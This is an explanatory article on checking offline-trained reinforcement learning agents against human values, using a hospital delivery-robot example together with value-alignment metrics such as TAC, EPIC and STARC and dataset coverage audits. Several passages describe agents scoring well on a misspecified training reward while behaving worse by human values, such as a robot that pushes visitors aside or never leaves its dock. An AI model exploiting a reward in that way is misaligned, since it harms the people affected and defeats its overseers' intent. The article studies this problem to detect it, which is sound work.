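# Checking whether an offline-trained reinforcement learning agent matches human values before deployment

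## How agents are trained from records of human behaviour, and why they need checking

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions that collect as much numerical reward as possible. The agent usually learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour after observing what follows each action. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed record of past decisions, most often people's, and acts in the world for the first time when it is deployed. Health care and driving are standard candidates for this method because a half-trained agent experimenting on patients or in traffic would be dangerous.

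Learning offline makes training safer, but it also makes an agent's bad habits harder to notice. When an agent learns by trial and error, its developers can watch it pick up a bad habit and step in. An offline agent doesn't act during training, so its bad habits first appear in front of a real patient or pedestrian unless someone finds them beforehand.

### States, rewards and a delivery robot

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) sets out the vocabulary that researchers still use. To illustrate it, suppose a hospital robot carrying supplies comes to a crowded corridor. That situation is a *state*. The robot can take one of two *actions*. It can go through, which causes no delay but makes one person step aside, or it can wait, which takes two minutes. A *policy* is a rule, such as "wait nine times out of ten", that gives an action, or a probability for each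 action, in every state.

A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action. The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode, such as one delivery round, often with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward of −2 three steps ahead counts as about −1.5. A *value function* gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows a given policy from then on. The *Q-function* gives the expected return if the agent takes a particular action in that state and then follows the policy. A *Markov decision process* consists of the states, actions, rewards and discount, plus the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

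People at the hospital value a minute of delay at −1 and a displaced person at −5, so for them waiting scores −2 and going through scores −5. The engineers' training reward counts only minutes, so waiting scores −2 and going through scores 0. In the log, the human operators who steered the robot waited 90% of the time, but the trained policy goes through 60% of the time.

### Copying the operators

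The simplest way to learn from a record is to copy it. Behavioural cloning treats the person's action in each recorded state as correct and trains the policy to choose it with high probability. It needs no reward function. A perfect clone of the hospital's operators would wait 90% of the time, as they did. According to *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026), today's large-scale robot control relies mainly on this technique and its relatives.

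The weakness of behavioural cloning is that errors compound. Suppose the clone errs with probability ε in states like those in the record, and an episode lasts H steps. One error can take it to a state unlike any in the record, where ε no longer applies and it may keep erring until the episode ends. Because this can happen at any step and affect up to H steps, the best available bound on the expected number of mistakes grows with H²ε. If developers could run the policy and have an expert label the states it reached, the bound would grow only with Hε, as Levine and colleagues explain. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, that would lower the bound from about 100 mistakes, which guarantees nothing in a 100-step episode, to about one.

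The underlying problem is *distribution shift*, which means that the situations in the data differ from those the policy encounters when it acts.

The error that developers measure during cloning is also a poor guide to behaviour, so they still need to watch what the policy does even when that error is low. Park and Levine built a simulated robot benchmark whose scripted demonstrators have three features that they attribute to human demonstrators: a narrow range of movement, dependence on earlier events, and a variety of strategies. On two tasks, success did not generally fall during training, even though the error on held-out demonstrations kept growing. When that error was lowest, success was well below its final level. They also found that a larger dataset from the same source could produce a slightly worse policy, which they could not definitively explain.

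### Learning from rewards in a fixed record

Offline reinforcement learning aims to do better than the people in the record. The basic recipe goes like this:

1. Engineers store the record as rows, each with a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state.
2. The algorithm fits a Q-function. It adjusts the value of each recorded action towards the recorded reward plus the discounted value of what the current policy would do next: Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ·Q(s′, a′).
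3. The algorithm shifts the policy towards the actions with the highest Q-values.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for as long as training lasts. Then the engineers freeze the policy and deploy it.

Because offline reinforcement learning tracks the consequences of actions, it can combine good parts of different episodes into a course of action that nobody in the record followed from start to finish. Whether this works better than plain copying depends on the data. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, showed that with flawless demonstrators and no helpful structure in the environment, the two approaches do equally badly, since neither has data on states missing from the record. Offline reinforcement learning does better when the data are noisy and episodes are long. It can also do better with near-expert data if reward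 comes only on success, or if only a few states require exactly the right action.

Their bound for cloning includes a term for how far the demonstrators fall short of the best policy, and more data does not shrink that term. The hospital's operators go through 10% of the time, so by human values they score an average of 0.3 less per encounter than if they always waited. A clone inherits that loss however long the log grows. A learner with the right reward could remove it, but the robot had the wrong reward.

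### Why actions nobody took look attractive

The problem arises in step 2, because the action a comes from the record but a′ comes from the policy being trained, which may pick an action no operator ever took. The Q-function then has to estimate the value of an action it has no data on. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named the resulting mistake *extrapolation error* in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*.

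Extrapolation errors can fall in either direction, but they don't cancel out, because step 3 picks the maximum. Suppose ten unrecorded actions are each truly worth −2, and each estimate is off by 1, upwards or downwards with equal odds. The chance that at least one action is estimated at −1 is 1,023 in 1,024, and the policy moves towards such an action. Step 2 then copies the inflated value back into the states that lead there. An online agent would correct the estimate by trying the action and receiving −2, but an offline agent can't try it.

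Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on a simulated one-legged hopper. They trained a standard algorithm offline on three kinds of data: a large and varied record, a record from an expert, and the experience that a second agent, running the same algorithm, was collecting and learning from at the time. In each case, the offline agent did markedly worse than the agent that produced the data. This happened even when both agents learned from identical data and differed only in that one had produced it. With the expert's record, the offline agent soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates rose uncontrollably.

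More data of the same kind does not generally help. In another simulated task that Levine and colleagues describe, the offline agent's real return rose at first and then collapsed during training, even with larger datasets. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same diagnosis, tracing overestimation to the policy's queries about unfamiliar actions. The important factor is coverage, the extent to which the log contains the situations and actions that the new policy would produce.

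### Conservative training

The standard remedy is pessimism, or conservatism, about whatever the record doesn't contain. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) calls conservatism the field's dominant design principle, and it takes several forms.

One form of offline training keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the log. A common version multiplies the operators' probability for each action by exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's value under the training reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A larger α keeps the policy closer to the log. In the robot's case, going through is worth 0 and waiting is worth −2. With α at about 0.77, the probability of going through rises from the operators' 10% to the robot's 60%. With α at 2, it would rise to 23%.

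Levine and colleagues point out that closeness of this kind can be too strict, because it ties the policy to the operators' frequencies even where the operators chose badly. They see more promise in a looser rule that forbids only actions that are absent or very rare in the data. That rule would work very badly for the robot. Operators went through in 10% of encounters, which is often enough that the rule would let the robot go through every time, and doing so would score higher on the training reward.

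Another form acts on the Q-values instead of the policy. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which adds a penalty to step 2. The penalty lowers the Q-values of actions the learner currently favours and raises those of actions in the record. If the penalty is strong enough and the assumptions of the paper's proof hold, the policy's estimated value is very likely no higher than its true value. CQL often reached two to five times the final return of earlier methods. A third approach estimates how uncertain each Q-value is, for instance by training several Q-functions and measuring how much they disagree, and lowers the uncertain ones.

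All of this protects against wrong estimates of the training return, but not against a training reward that leaves out something people care about. The robot's Q-values are exactly right, because going through adds no time.

Pessimism also makes good behaviour harder to interpret. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained several offline algorithms on dozens of benchmark datasets after replacing the rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the negative of the true reward. The resulting policies often behaved well anyway, and some beat policies trained on the true reward. They argue that a pessimistic learner stays close to its data, and because data collectors tend to cut failures short, staying close to the data already produces sensible behaviour. They warn that the same bias can also favour bad behaviour, in which case even a correct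 reward would not produce the right behaviour. They suggest routinely training on deliberately wrong rewards as a comparison, to see how much of a policy's performance comes from the data alone. This test takes few resources and needs no new interaction with the world beyond the developers' existing evaluation.

### What people put into the record

"Human data" covers several quite different things, and they don't support the same conclusions.

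A *demonstration* is behaviour that someone performs to teach. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes it as absolute feedback, usually about a long stretch of behaviour such as a whole episode. A *routine log* looks the same in a database, but it records people just doing their jobs. The operator who went through the crowd may have thought it was right, or may have been in a hurry. Treating logs as demonstrations means treating every shortcut as behaviour the agent should learn.

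The other kinds are judgements. With *good/bad labels*, a person marks particular actions as acceptable or not. In *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, Poole and Lee (2026) had a human evaluator do this while watching replays of a navigation task, and applied each label to the preceding 600 milliseconds because people react late. With a *pairwise preference*, a person says which of two episodes is better. This is easy to do, but the answer is purely relative. If one robot run displaces two people and another displaces three, a sensible judge prefers the first, but the answer doesn't show that both were bad. This is Poole and Lee's main objection to preferences in tasks with many steps. An *end-of-episode rating*, or *human return*, is one person's score for the whole run. It is absolute and can reflect things no engineer thought to count, but it doesn't show which moment spoiled the run.

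The list could be longer. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses six kinds of feedback, including corrections and descriptions, and describes them as only a selection.

Tuning a language model on a fixed set of preference pairs is a special case of offline reinforcement learning. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and in the simplest setting the episode ends after one step. *OffSeeker* (2026), a project on research agents, describes Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) as a widely used offline method. DPO raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones while keeping the model near its starting point, much as the robot's policy stays near the operators'.

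The same concerns apply to training on fixed preference data. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) adds a pessimistic term to discourage outputs unlike those in the data, and *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites evidence that learning from a model's own new responses often works better than learning from fixed ones. It also matters whose preferences the data records, since the roughly 21,000 pairs in *OffSeeker* came from a language model's scores rather than from people.

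### Task, limits and choices

Checking an offline agent means asking whether the policy does the task, whether it stays within stated limits, and whether it chooses as people would want when the task and limits leave it a choice. These questions are easy to confuse. The robot could deliver every package and break no rule, yet still choose badly several times an hour by making visitors step aside, which no rule forbids.

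A high training return does not settle any of these questions, including whether the agent does its task. The return that developers see during training may be an overestimate, and even an accurate return can come from behaviour that doesn't accomplish the task. For example, if the reward only penalises minutes lost in corridors, a robot that never left its dock would get a perfect score of 0.

Poole and Lee set a speed limit for a simulated hopper and measured misalignment as the share of steps that broke it. The training data mixed runs that kept to the limit with runs that mostly exceeded it. Two imitation methods, one of them behavioural cloning, produced agents that earned far higher returns than the demonstrators that kept to the limit, and broke it far more often. The demonstrators were trained programs standing in for people, so the test provides little evidence about human data specifically,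 but higher return can come with more violations whoever the demonstrators are.

In a classroom trial, Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, compared two offline policies in a tutoring system where students decide how to work on each problem and the policy can overrule them. One policy learned by matching expert demonstrations, and the other learned by CQL from a much larger historical record. Students taught under the demonstration-based policy scored better on tests, after adjusting for their starting level, and were overruled less than half as often as those under the CQL policy. Because the policies differed in both data and method, the trial can't show which mattered. Evaluators have to measure overruling separately because test scores don't reveal how often it happens.

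For the robot, the whole comparison fits in a few lines, with returns per encounter.

| Policy | Goes through | Training return | Return by human values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 0% | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Logged operators | 10% | −1.8 | −2.3 |
| Trained robot | 60% | −0.8 | −3.8 |
| Always go through | 100% | 0 | −5.0 |

The robot's average return under the training reward is −0.8, because 40% of encounters score −2 and the rest score 0. Under human values its average is −3.8, because 40% score −2 and 60% score −5. The robot therefore does comfortably better than the operators by the training reward but much worse by human values, even though it could have achieved −2. The training reward ranks all four policies in the reverse of the order people would give them. The returns in this small example can be calculated directly, but for a real policy a checker has to estimate them from data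 produced by other people's choices. This is called off-policy evaluation.

The verdict also depends on the −5 for stepping aside. If people minded stepping aside only as much as losing one minute, the robot would score −1.4 and the operators −1.9, so the robot would be better behaved.

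## Stating human values in a form a policy can be tested against

The verdict on the delivery robot depended on the −5 penalty for making a person step aside, and someone has to choose that number. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 papers, several of which report that people are poor at putting preferences into explicit statements or numbers and struggle to state their values without concrete examples. The review also finds that researchers use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably, and suggests keeping them distinct. A value is general, such as consideration for visitors. A goal is what the value means in one setting, such as keeping the corridors comfortable. A preference is a priority between options, such as waiting two minutes rather than pushing through. A policy acts in particular situations, so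 a checker needs something about as concrete as a preference.

### Four standards and what they miss

Evaluators can state what people want as a reward function, a limit on costs, preferences between trajectories, or right-or-wrong labels on single actions.

A reward function can score any behavior, so it can compare any two policies, including ones nobody has seen. But its writers must decide how much each outcome counts against the others. By setting the reward at −5 per displaced person, the hospital has committed itself to a robot that pushes through whenever waiting would take more than five minutes, which perhaps nobody there intended. Anything the writers leave out counts as zero. The engineers' reward left out displaced people, and the hospital's version leaves out, say, blocking a fire door.

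A cost limit avoids the need for an exchange rate by counting one kind of harm separately and capping it. The usual formal version is a constrained Markov decision process, in which the best policy has the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays under the cap. The speed limit in Poole and Lee's hopper experiment was a cost limit. Suppose the hospital allows 0.1 displaced people per crowded encounter, which is the operators' own rate. The robot displaces 0.6, so it fails. But the cap doesn't distinguish between policies that satisfy it. A robot trained only to save minutes under this cap would push through in exactly 10% of crowded encounters, even though people would rather it never did. If one ward had a tenth of the crowded encounters, the robot could also satisfy the cap by always pushing through there and never elsewhere.

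Preferences are easier to collect. A person compares two *trajectories*, which are sequences of states and actions from whole episodes or parts of them. Most methods then assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring trajectory 1 is exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)), where R₁ and R₂ are the trajectories' returns under the person's own reward function. If waiting has a return of −2 and going through has a return of −5, a person would choose waiting about 95% of the time under this model. Each answer carries at most one bit of information (Zhou and Biyik, 2026, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*), so learning a reward function this way can take thousands of questions.

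Poole and Lee object that the preferred trajectory may still be unacceptable, and asking more questions can't fix this. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) note in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant to the reward in this model leaves every probability unchanged, so returns of 98 and 95 would produce the same probabilities as −2 and −5.

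Careful ranking can recover the strength of preferences. Choi and colleagues place each new trajectory in a ranked list by binary search, asking the person to compare it with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Sixteen trajectories take at most 49 questions and yield 120 ordered pairs, if the person's judgements are consistent. Learning whether the top of the list is good enough still requires an absolute judgement, such as an end-of-episode rating.

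A right-or-wrong label judges a single action without comparing it to others. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024) describes a test with 140,000 recorded episodes of a robot arm stacking objects, 40,000 of them with each step marked accept or reject. Cloning all the episodes gave mediocre results because so many were bad, and the reject labels helped by masking the bad ones. The labels came from a trained value function, so the test shows that a learner can use such labels but not how reliably people would supply them. Right-or-wrong labels omit severity, since brushing someone's sleeve and breaking their hip are both marked "wrong". They also miss problems that build up over many actions. If waiting is always labelled right, a robot that meets fifteen crowds can arrive half an hour late without taking a wrong action.

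### How far short is too far

Given a reward function that people accept, the most exact standard available comes from Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*. They call a policy π *ε-value aligned* if

V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s,

where V\*(s) is the best value any policy could achieve from s and V^π(s) is the value of following π from there, both by the human's reward function. Alignment is exact when ε is 0.

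In a crowded corridor the best available value is −2, from waiting. The robot's value is −3.8, so it falls short by 1.8. The operators fall short by 0.3, and a policy that always went through would fall short by 3. Each percentage point increase in how often a policy goes through lowers its value by 0.03, so setting ε at 0.5 allows a policy that goes through in one crowded encounter out of six.

Because the definition covers every state, a robot that falls short only in crowded corridors has a shortfall of 1.8 even if just one corridor in twenty is crowded. Its average shortfall would be 0.09 per corridor, which looks harmless. These figures treat each encounter as a separate episode. Over a round with five crowds ahead and no discounting, the same behaviour falls short by 9, so ε means little without a stated time span.

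Brown and colleagues then define a verification test as the smallest set of questions that keeps two error rates within bounds. A policy that falls short by more than ε must have only a small probability of passing, and a policy within ε must have only a small probability of failing. The two probability limits and ε are inputs, so someone must choose them before the test can be designed.

Fixing these numbers early also makes it harder to adjust them to fit a result. Someone who already knows that the robot falls short by 1.8 can usually find an argument for setting ε at 2. The reward function is just as easy to adjust. With ε at 0.5, the robot passes if a displaced person counts for 2.8 minutes instead of 5. Neither change would seem outrageous, so the hospital should write down the reward weights, ε and the tolerated rate of false passes before anyone sees a result.

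### Whose number is it?

McKinlay and colleagues distinguish the technical problem of making a system follow given values from the normative problem of deciding which values it should follow and who should choose them. They found far more work on the technical problem. They also warn that when a small group of developers makes these decisions, the consequences fall on people who don't share the developers' values.

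Averaging people's answers can hide this problem. Suppose the hospital's −5 came from equal numbers of ward staff, who say −1 because late supplies make their work harder, and visitors, who say −9. Both groups count a lost minute as −1. The shortfalls per crowded encounter are then:

| Policy | Ward staff (−1) | Average (−5) | Visitors (−9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logged operators | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
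| Trained robot | 0.4 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Always go through | 0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |

With ε at 0.5, the operators pass under the average weight but fail for both groups. The robot passes for the staff and fails badly for the visitors. No policy passes for both. The policy that minimizes the larger shortfall goes through one time in eight and leaves each group 0.875 short. The hospital has to decide whether to accept that compromise or favor the visitors, and the middle column doesn't show that this decision is needed.

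In *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) represent such differences by making the reward a list with one entry per value and giving each person their own weights for adding up the entries. For the robot, waiting would score (−2 minutes, 0 people) and going through (0 minutes, −1 person). Staff and visitors could agree on these entries, but staff could weight them 1 to 1 and visitors 1 to 9. The researchers tried the method only in two simulations, one about firefighting and one about choosing routes through a road network. In the route simulation, correlations between the values made people's weights harder to learn.

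Another option is to learn one reward model per rater. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, did this for two simulated robot tasks, turning the ratings from each of six or seven people into thousands of preference pairs. But they scored the resulting agents by the benchmark's own reward and averaged over raters, so their results don't show where the raters disagreed. To find that out, an evaluator could score every candidate policy with every rater's model and report the worst result beside the mean.

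### Checking a reward function against a ranking

A simple way to check a reward function is to see whether it orders real episodes as people do. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (TAC), from Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measures this. A person ranks some trajectories, an evaluator computes each one's return under the reward being checked, and the two orderings go into a standard statistic called Kendall's tau-b:

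TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones.

Here are four delivery rounds:

| Round | Minutes lost | People displaced | Return by human values | Training return |
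|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | −7 | −2 |
| C | 4 | 1 | −9 | −4 |
| D | 0 | 2 | −10 | 0 |

People rank the rounds A, B, C, D from best to worst. The training reward ranks D first, then B, with A and C tied. The two rankings agree on one of the six pairs (B over C) and disagree on four. The remaining pair, A and C, is tied only under the training reward. TAC is therefore (1 − 4) / √(6 × 5), or about −0.55, a clear warning that the training reward conflicts with people's preferences.

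High scores are harder to interpret because TAC gives every reversed pair the same weight. Muslimani and colleagues use a driving example in which a safe trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A driver who crashes one time in ten earns 4 on average and so ranks above the parked car, but most people would rather stay parked. With one pair out of six reversed, TAC is still fairly high at 0.67, though that error could put a dangerous driver on the road. An evaluator should therefore read the list of reversed pairs as well as the score.

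TAC is designed to stay the same when rewards change in ways that don't affect which behaviour is better. One such change is multiplying all rewards by a positive number. Another is *potential shaping*, often used to speed up training, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step for some function Φ of the state. For instance, engineers might reward the robot for getting closer to the ward and take the reward back if it retreats. Over a long episode these additions cancel out, except for a term that depends on the starting state. The trajectories in each comparison therefore need the same starting state, or the same mix of starting states, or shaping can reverse their order.

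The choice of trajectories matters more than their number. In a small grid world, scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200. Muslimani and colleagues advise picking trajectories that show different kinds of behaviour, since a narrow sample can miss errors in the behaviour it leaves out. For an offline agent, the sample usually comes from the log, so a reward that fails only in situations missing from the log can still score 1.

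Two small user studies tested whether TAC helps people choose rewards. In the 2025 study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for an agent that has to find food and water on a 4 × 4 grid. They all saw an "expert" ranking of 12 trajectories, which came from the task's own performance measure. The same measure determined which agent was better. Participants picked the reward that produced the better agent 65% of the time without TAC, 93% with TAC, and 95% with TAC plus a plot of the two rankings. Their perceived workload on a scale from 1 to 7 was 3.19, 1.96 and 1.83, respectively. The study shows that TAC helps practitioners match a known ranking, but it doesn't test whether the ranking captures what a person wants.

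In the more demanding 2026 study, another 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft, guided by one researcher's judgements on pairs of video clips. After every change, all 11 saw the returns for each pair, and six also saw the TAC score. Agents trained on the final rewards from those six landed on the pad 63% of the time, against 20% for the other five (p = 0.042). With groups this small and standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The work was still slow with TAC, as participants changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it.

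Muslimani and colleagues later trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of TAC directly. This is a sensible use of TAC, but a reward tuned on a set of rankings, by hand or by algorithm, needs a final check against new rankings.

### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

If the hospital already has a reward function it trusts, or one learned from each rater, an evaluator can compare reward functions directly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains why the alternative, training an agent on the new reward and watching it, can mislead. Suppose a person prefers place A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B third. The agent goes to A, so it appears to match the person's preferences. If A is closed after deployment, the agent goes to C, the person's last choice.

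Their measure, *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC), starts by removing any potential shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for randomly drawn states and actions, and E is the average over those draws. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance ranges from 0 for perfect positive correlation to 1 for perfect negative correlation.

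For the robot, each encounter is a single step, so the adjustment subtracts the average reward over the two actions. In crowded corridors, the hospital's reward becomes +1.5 for waiting and −1.5 for going through, while the training reward becomes −1 and +1. In these corridors alone, the correlation is −1 and the distance is 1. In empty corridors, both rewards give 0 for the direct route and −2 for a two-minute detour. If 90% of the transitions come from empty corridors and both actions are equally common in each type of corridor, the overall correlation rises to 0.71 and the distance drops to 0.38, even though the two rewards are still exactly opposed in crowded corridors.

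Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance between two reward functions limits *regret*, the return lost, as measured by one function, from following the best policy for the other. The limit loosens as the transitions chosen to compute the distance under-represent what those best policies would do. They also suggest using the distance to group reward models learned from different data or by different techniques. Grouping reward models learned from different raters would show whether their disagreement is scattered or divides them into distinct groups.

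STARC (standardised reward comparison) strengthens the guarantee. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) also remove differences in how a reward depends on the next state, as long as the expected reward for each action stays the same. They then rescale the two rewards and measure the distance between them, which is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. The distance bounds worst-case regret from above and below, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for low regret. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC gives no such guarantee. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

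Both measures are awkward to use offline. EPIC needs reward values for transitions between randomly combined states, including transitions that can't happen. A learned reward has no training data for those, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that its values become inaccurate there. Computing STARC requires knowing where actions lead. Skalse and colleagues don't consider this a serious limitation because a reinforcement learning agent can always sample more transitions, but an offline evaluator can't. Estimation also adds noise. In a simulated robot arm task, they estimated a distance of about 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is 0. The estimates still put the other rewards in the expected order, up to 1.71 for a reward and its exact negative. With that much noise, STARC can help rank candidate rewards, but a fixed pass mark would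 be unsafe.

### Good behaviour from a wrong reward

Offline agents often don't do what their reward encourages, but all these checks concern the reward and rely on the assumption that they do. Li and colleagues ran experiments with zero, random and negated rewards, covering five algorithms and about 16,000 trained agents, and many of the agents behaved well anyway.

Their paper shows how this happens in a grid world where the goal is to reach a key and avoid lava. Recording stopped whenever the data collector touched lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely, so the longest recorded trajectories were the ones that reached the key. A pessimistic learner assumes the worst about what follows when a trajectory is cut short, so it favoured long ones. It reached the key under all three wrong rewards, while a policy trained to imitate the same data failed. Li and colleagues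 prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm in effect maximises whatever reward it receives, subject to staying within the data over the long run.

The effect fades when the data leave more than one way to stay safe. On walking and hopping tasks with data from many different policies, agents trained with wrong rewards generally did worse than agents trained with the true one. On a running task where every episode lasted exactly 1,000 steps, so length carried no information, the wrong-reward agents mostly did no better than the behaviour in the data. Li and colleagues turn their comparison with wrong rewards into a score by dividing the best achievable return by the gap between it and the return of the worst of the three wrong-reward agents. If the best return is 100, the score is 5 when that agent gets 80 and 1 when it gets 0.

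The delivery robot had no such protection, because its log included operators going through crowds. If the engineers had deleted those rows, the log would have shown only waiting, and a sufficiently pessimistic learner would have waited even with a reward that counts only minutes. Li and colleagues tested this kind of filtering on a safety benchmark by removing every transition with a recorded cost and running two ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The algorithms did about as well as the best specialised method for each task, though costs stayed high on one family of tasks. Conversely, if the operators had always gone through, the same learner would have gone through even with the hospital's own reward.

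The training reward's TAC on the four rounds is −0.55 whichever log the engineers use, but the robot's behaviour would differ completely depending on the log. So whether a reward passes or fails its checks does not establish whether the policy trained on it is acceptable. A reward check can show which behaviour the agent is likely to favour where the data leave it a choice.

Later work supports the finding. Choi and colleagues concluded that the field's most popular benchmark can't show whether an algorithm has learned a reward well, because agents do well on it even with completely wrong rewards. They built new datasets to avoid this problem, and existing preference-based methods failed on many of the new tasks even with plenty of feedback. In *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025), researchers reversed patients' reward labels, and performance fell markedly only when every label was reversed.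 The researchers consider this good for safety, which is true as long as the recorded treatment was sound. However, it also makes good results from such a system weak evidence that it followed the patient's stated preferences.

*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) expresses the same division mathematically by splitting the upper bound on an offline policy's shortfall into two parts, one from uncertainty about the reward and one from the dataset. More reward labels from people shrink the reward part, especially when the labels cover states the optimal policy would visit, but they don't change the dataset part.

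## Checking the human data for gaps and hidden causes

The dataset needs an audit of its own. Much of that work comes before any calculation, and it starts with questions to the people who collected the log:

1. Who acted? Each row needs an operator code and a time, or nobody can check for individual habits later.
2. What instructions did they have? Operators with orders to clear a backlog will push through more crowds than operators with orders to put visitors first.
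3. What could they see? The auditor compares this with the fields in the log and with the sensors the agent will have.
4. Which outcomes did the log capture? It may hold arrival times but not stumbles or complaints, and staff may have deleted failed runs.
5. Which situations never occur? If operators parked the robot during every fire alarm, the log contains no alarms.

In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) trained policies on demonstrations in which operators chose one of a robot's two arms using cues that the robot's recorded camera views didn't show. The policies picked the correct arm 50% of the time, no better than chance. Accuracy rose to 100% when operators had to search for the target as part of the demonstration.

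### Measuring coverage

The simplest measure of coverage is a count for each situation and action. The delivery robot's log might look like this:

| Situation | Operators waited | Operators went through |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd of visitors | 1,350 | 150 |
| Oncoming stretcher | 400 | 0 |
| Fire alarm | 0 | 0 |

*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) turns such counts into a score by dividing the number of distinct state-action pairs in a dataset by the number in a reference dataset of the same size. The score is useful for comparing logs, but it doesn't give the share of all possible situations that a log covers. That share is extremely hard to estimate because, as *Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, nobody may know where the extremes lie. Breadth can also be the wrong goal because, according to *Generalizing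 Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), even broad coverage combined with good trajectories doesn't establish that there is enough data around the states a good policy would use. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) warns about logs from fixed rules, which pair each state with a single action. If the hospital's rule had been to always wait, even a million rows would include no examples of going through.

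A density ratio is how often the policy under test would produce a given situation and action, divided by how often that pair appears in the data. Suppose the robot and the operators meet crowds equally often, but the robot goes through them 60% of the time and the operators 10%. The ratio for going through a crowd is then 6, so each recorded pass-through has to count as six.

Larger problems have too many pairs to count. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, suggests training a classifier to distinguish pairs in the log from pairs the new policy would generate. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of both and gives a pair probability p of coming from the new policy, the ratio is p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 means a ratio of 4. However, the new policy's pairs have to come from a learned model of the environment, which is least reliable where the log has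 little data. Steier also caps extreme ratios to stabilise the results. An auditor should look at the largest ratios before capping them, because they show where the log has gaps. The same ratios can be used to calculate the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted episodes that would be as informative as the data.

Steier's leverage score measures how much an estimate depends on a single row. In the simplest case, where each pair of situation and action has its own feature, a row whose pair appears n times has a leverage of 1/n. Each of the 150 pass-throughs would score below 0.01, while a single pass-through beside a stretcher would score 1.

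Auditors can also fit a model of the operators and test whether it is *calibrated* on rows it hasn't seen. Where a calibrated model predicts a 10% chance of going through, operators go through about 10% of the time. Calibration matters because the density ratio divides by the predicted probability, so an estimate of 5% instead of 10% would double the robot's ratio from 6 to 12. Accuracy is the wrong test because a model that always predicts waiting is right for about 90% of the crowds. That model gives going through a probability of 0, and the ratio can't be computed by dividing by 0.

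Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) found in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* that an average error of 0.06 in these probabilities could shift a policy's estimated value by more than 50% in a simulated navigation task. They then modelled doctors' choices among 25 combinations of drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their neural network misplaced 21% of its probability for the mildest cases and 43% for the most severe, where data were scarcer. A simpler method based on what doctors did for similar patients misplaced between 13% and 21%. The benchmark, too, was based on similar patients, which favoured the simpler method, but the simpler method's probabilities also gave more accurate value estimates under a standard weighting technique.

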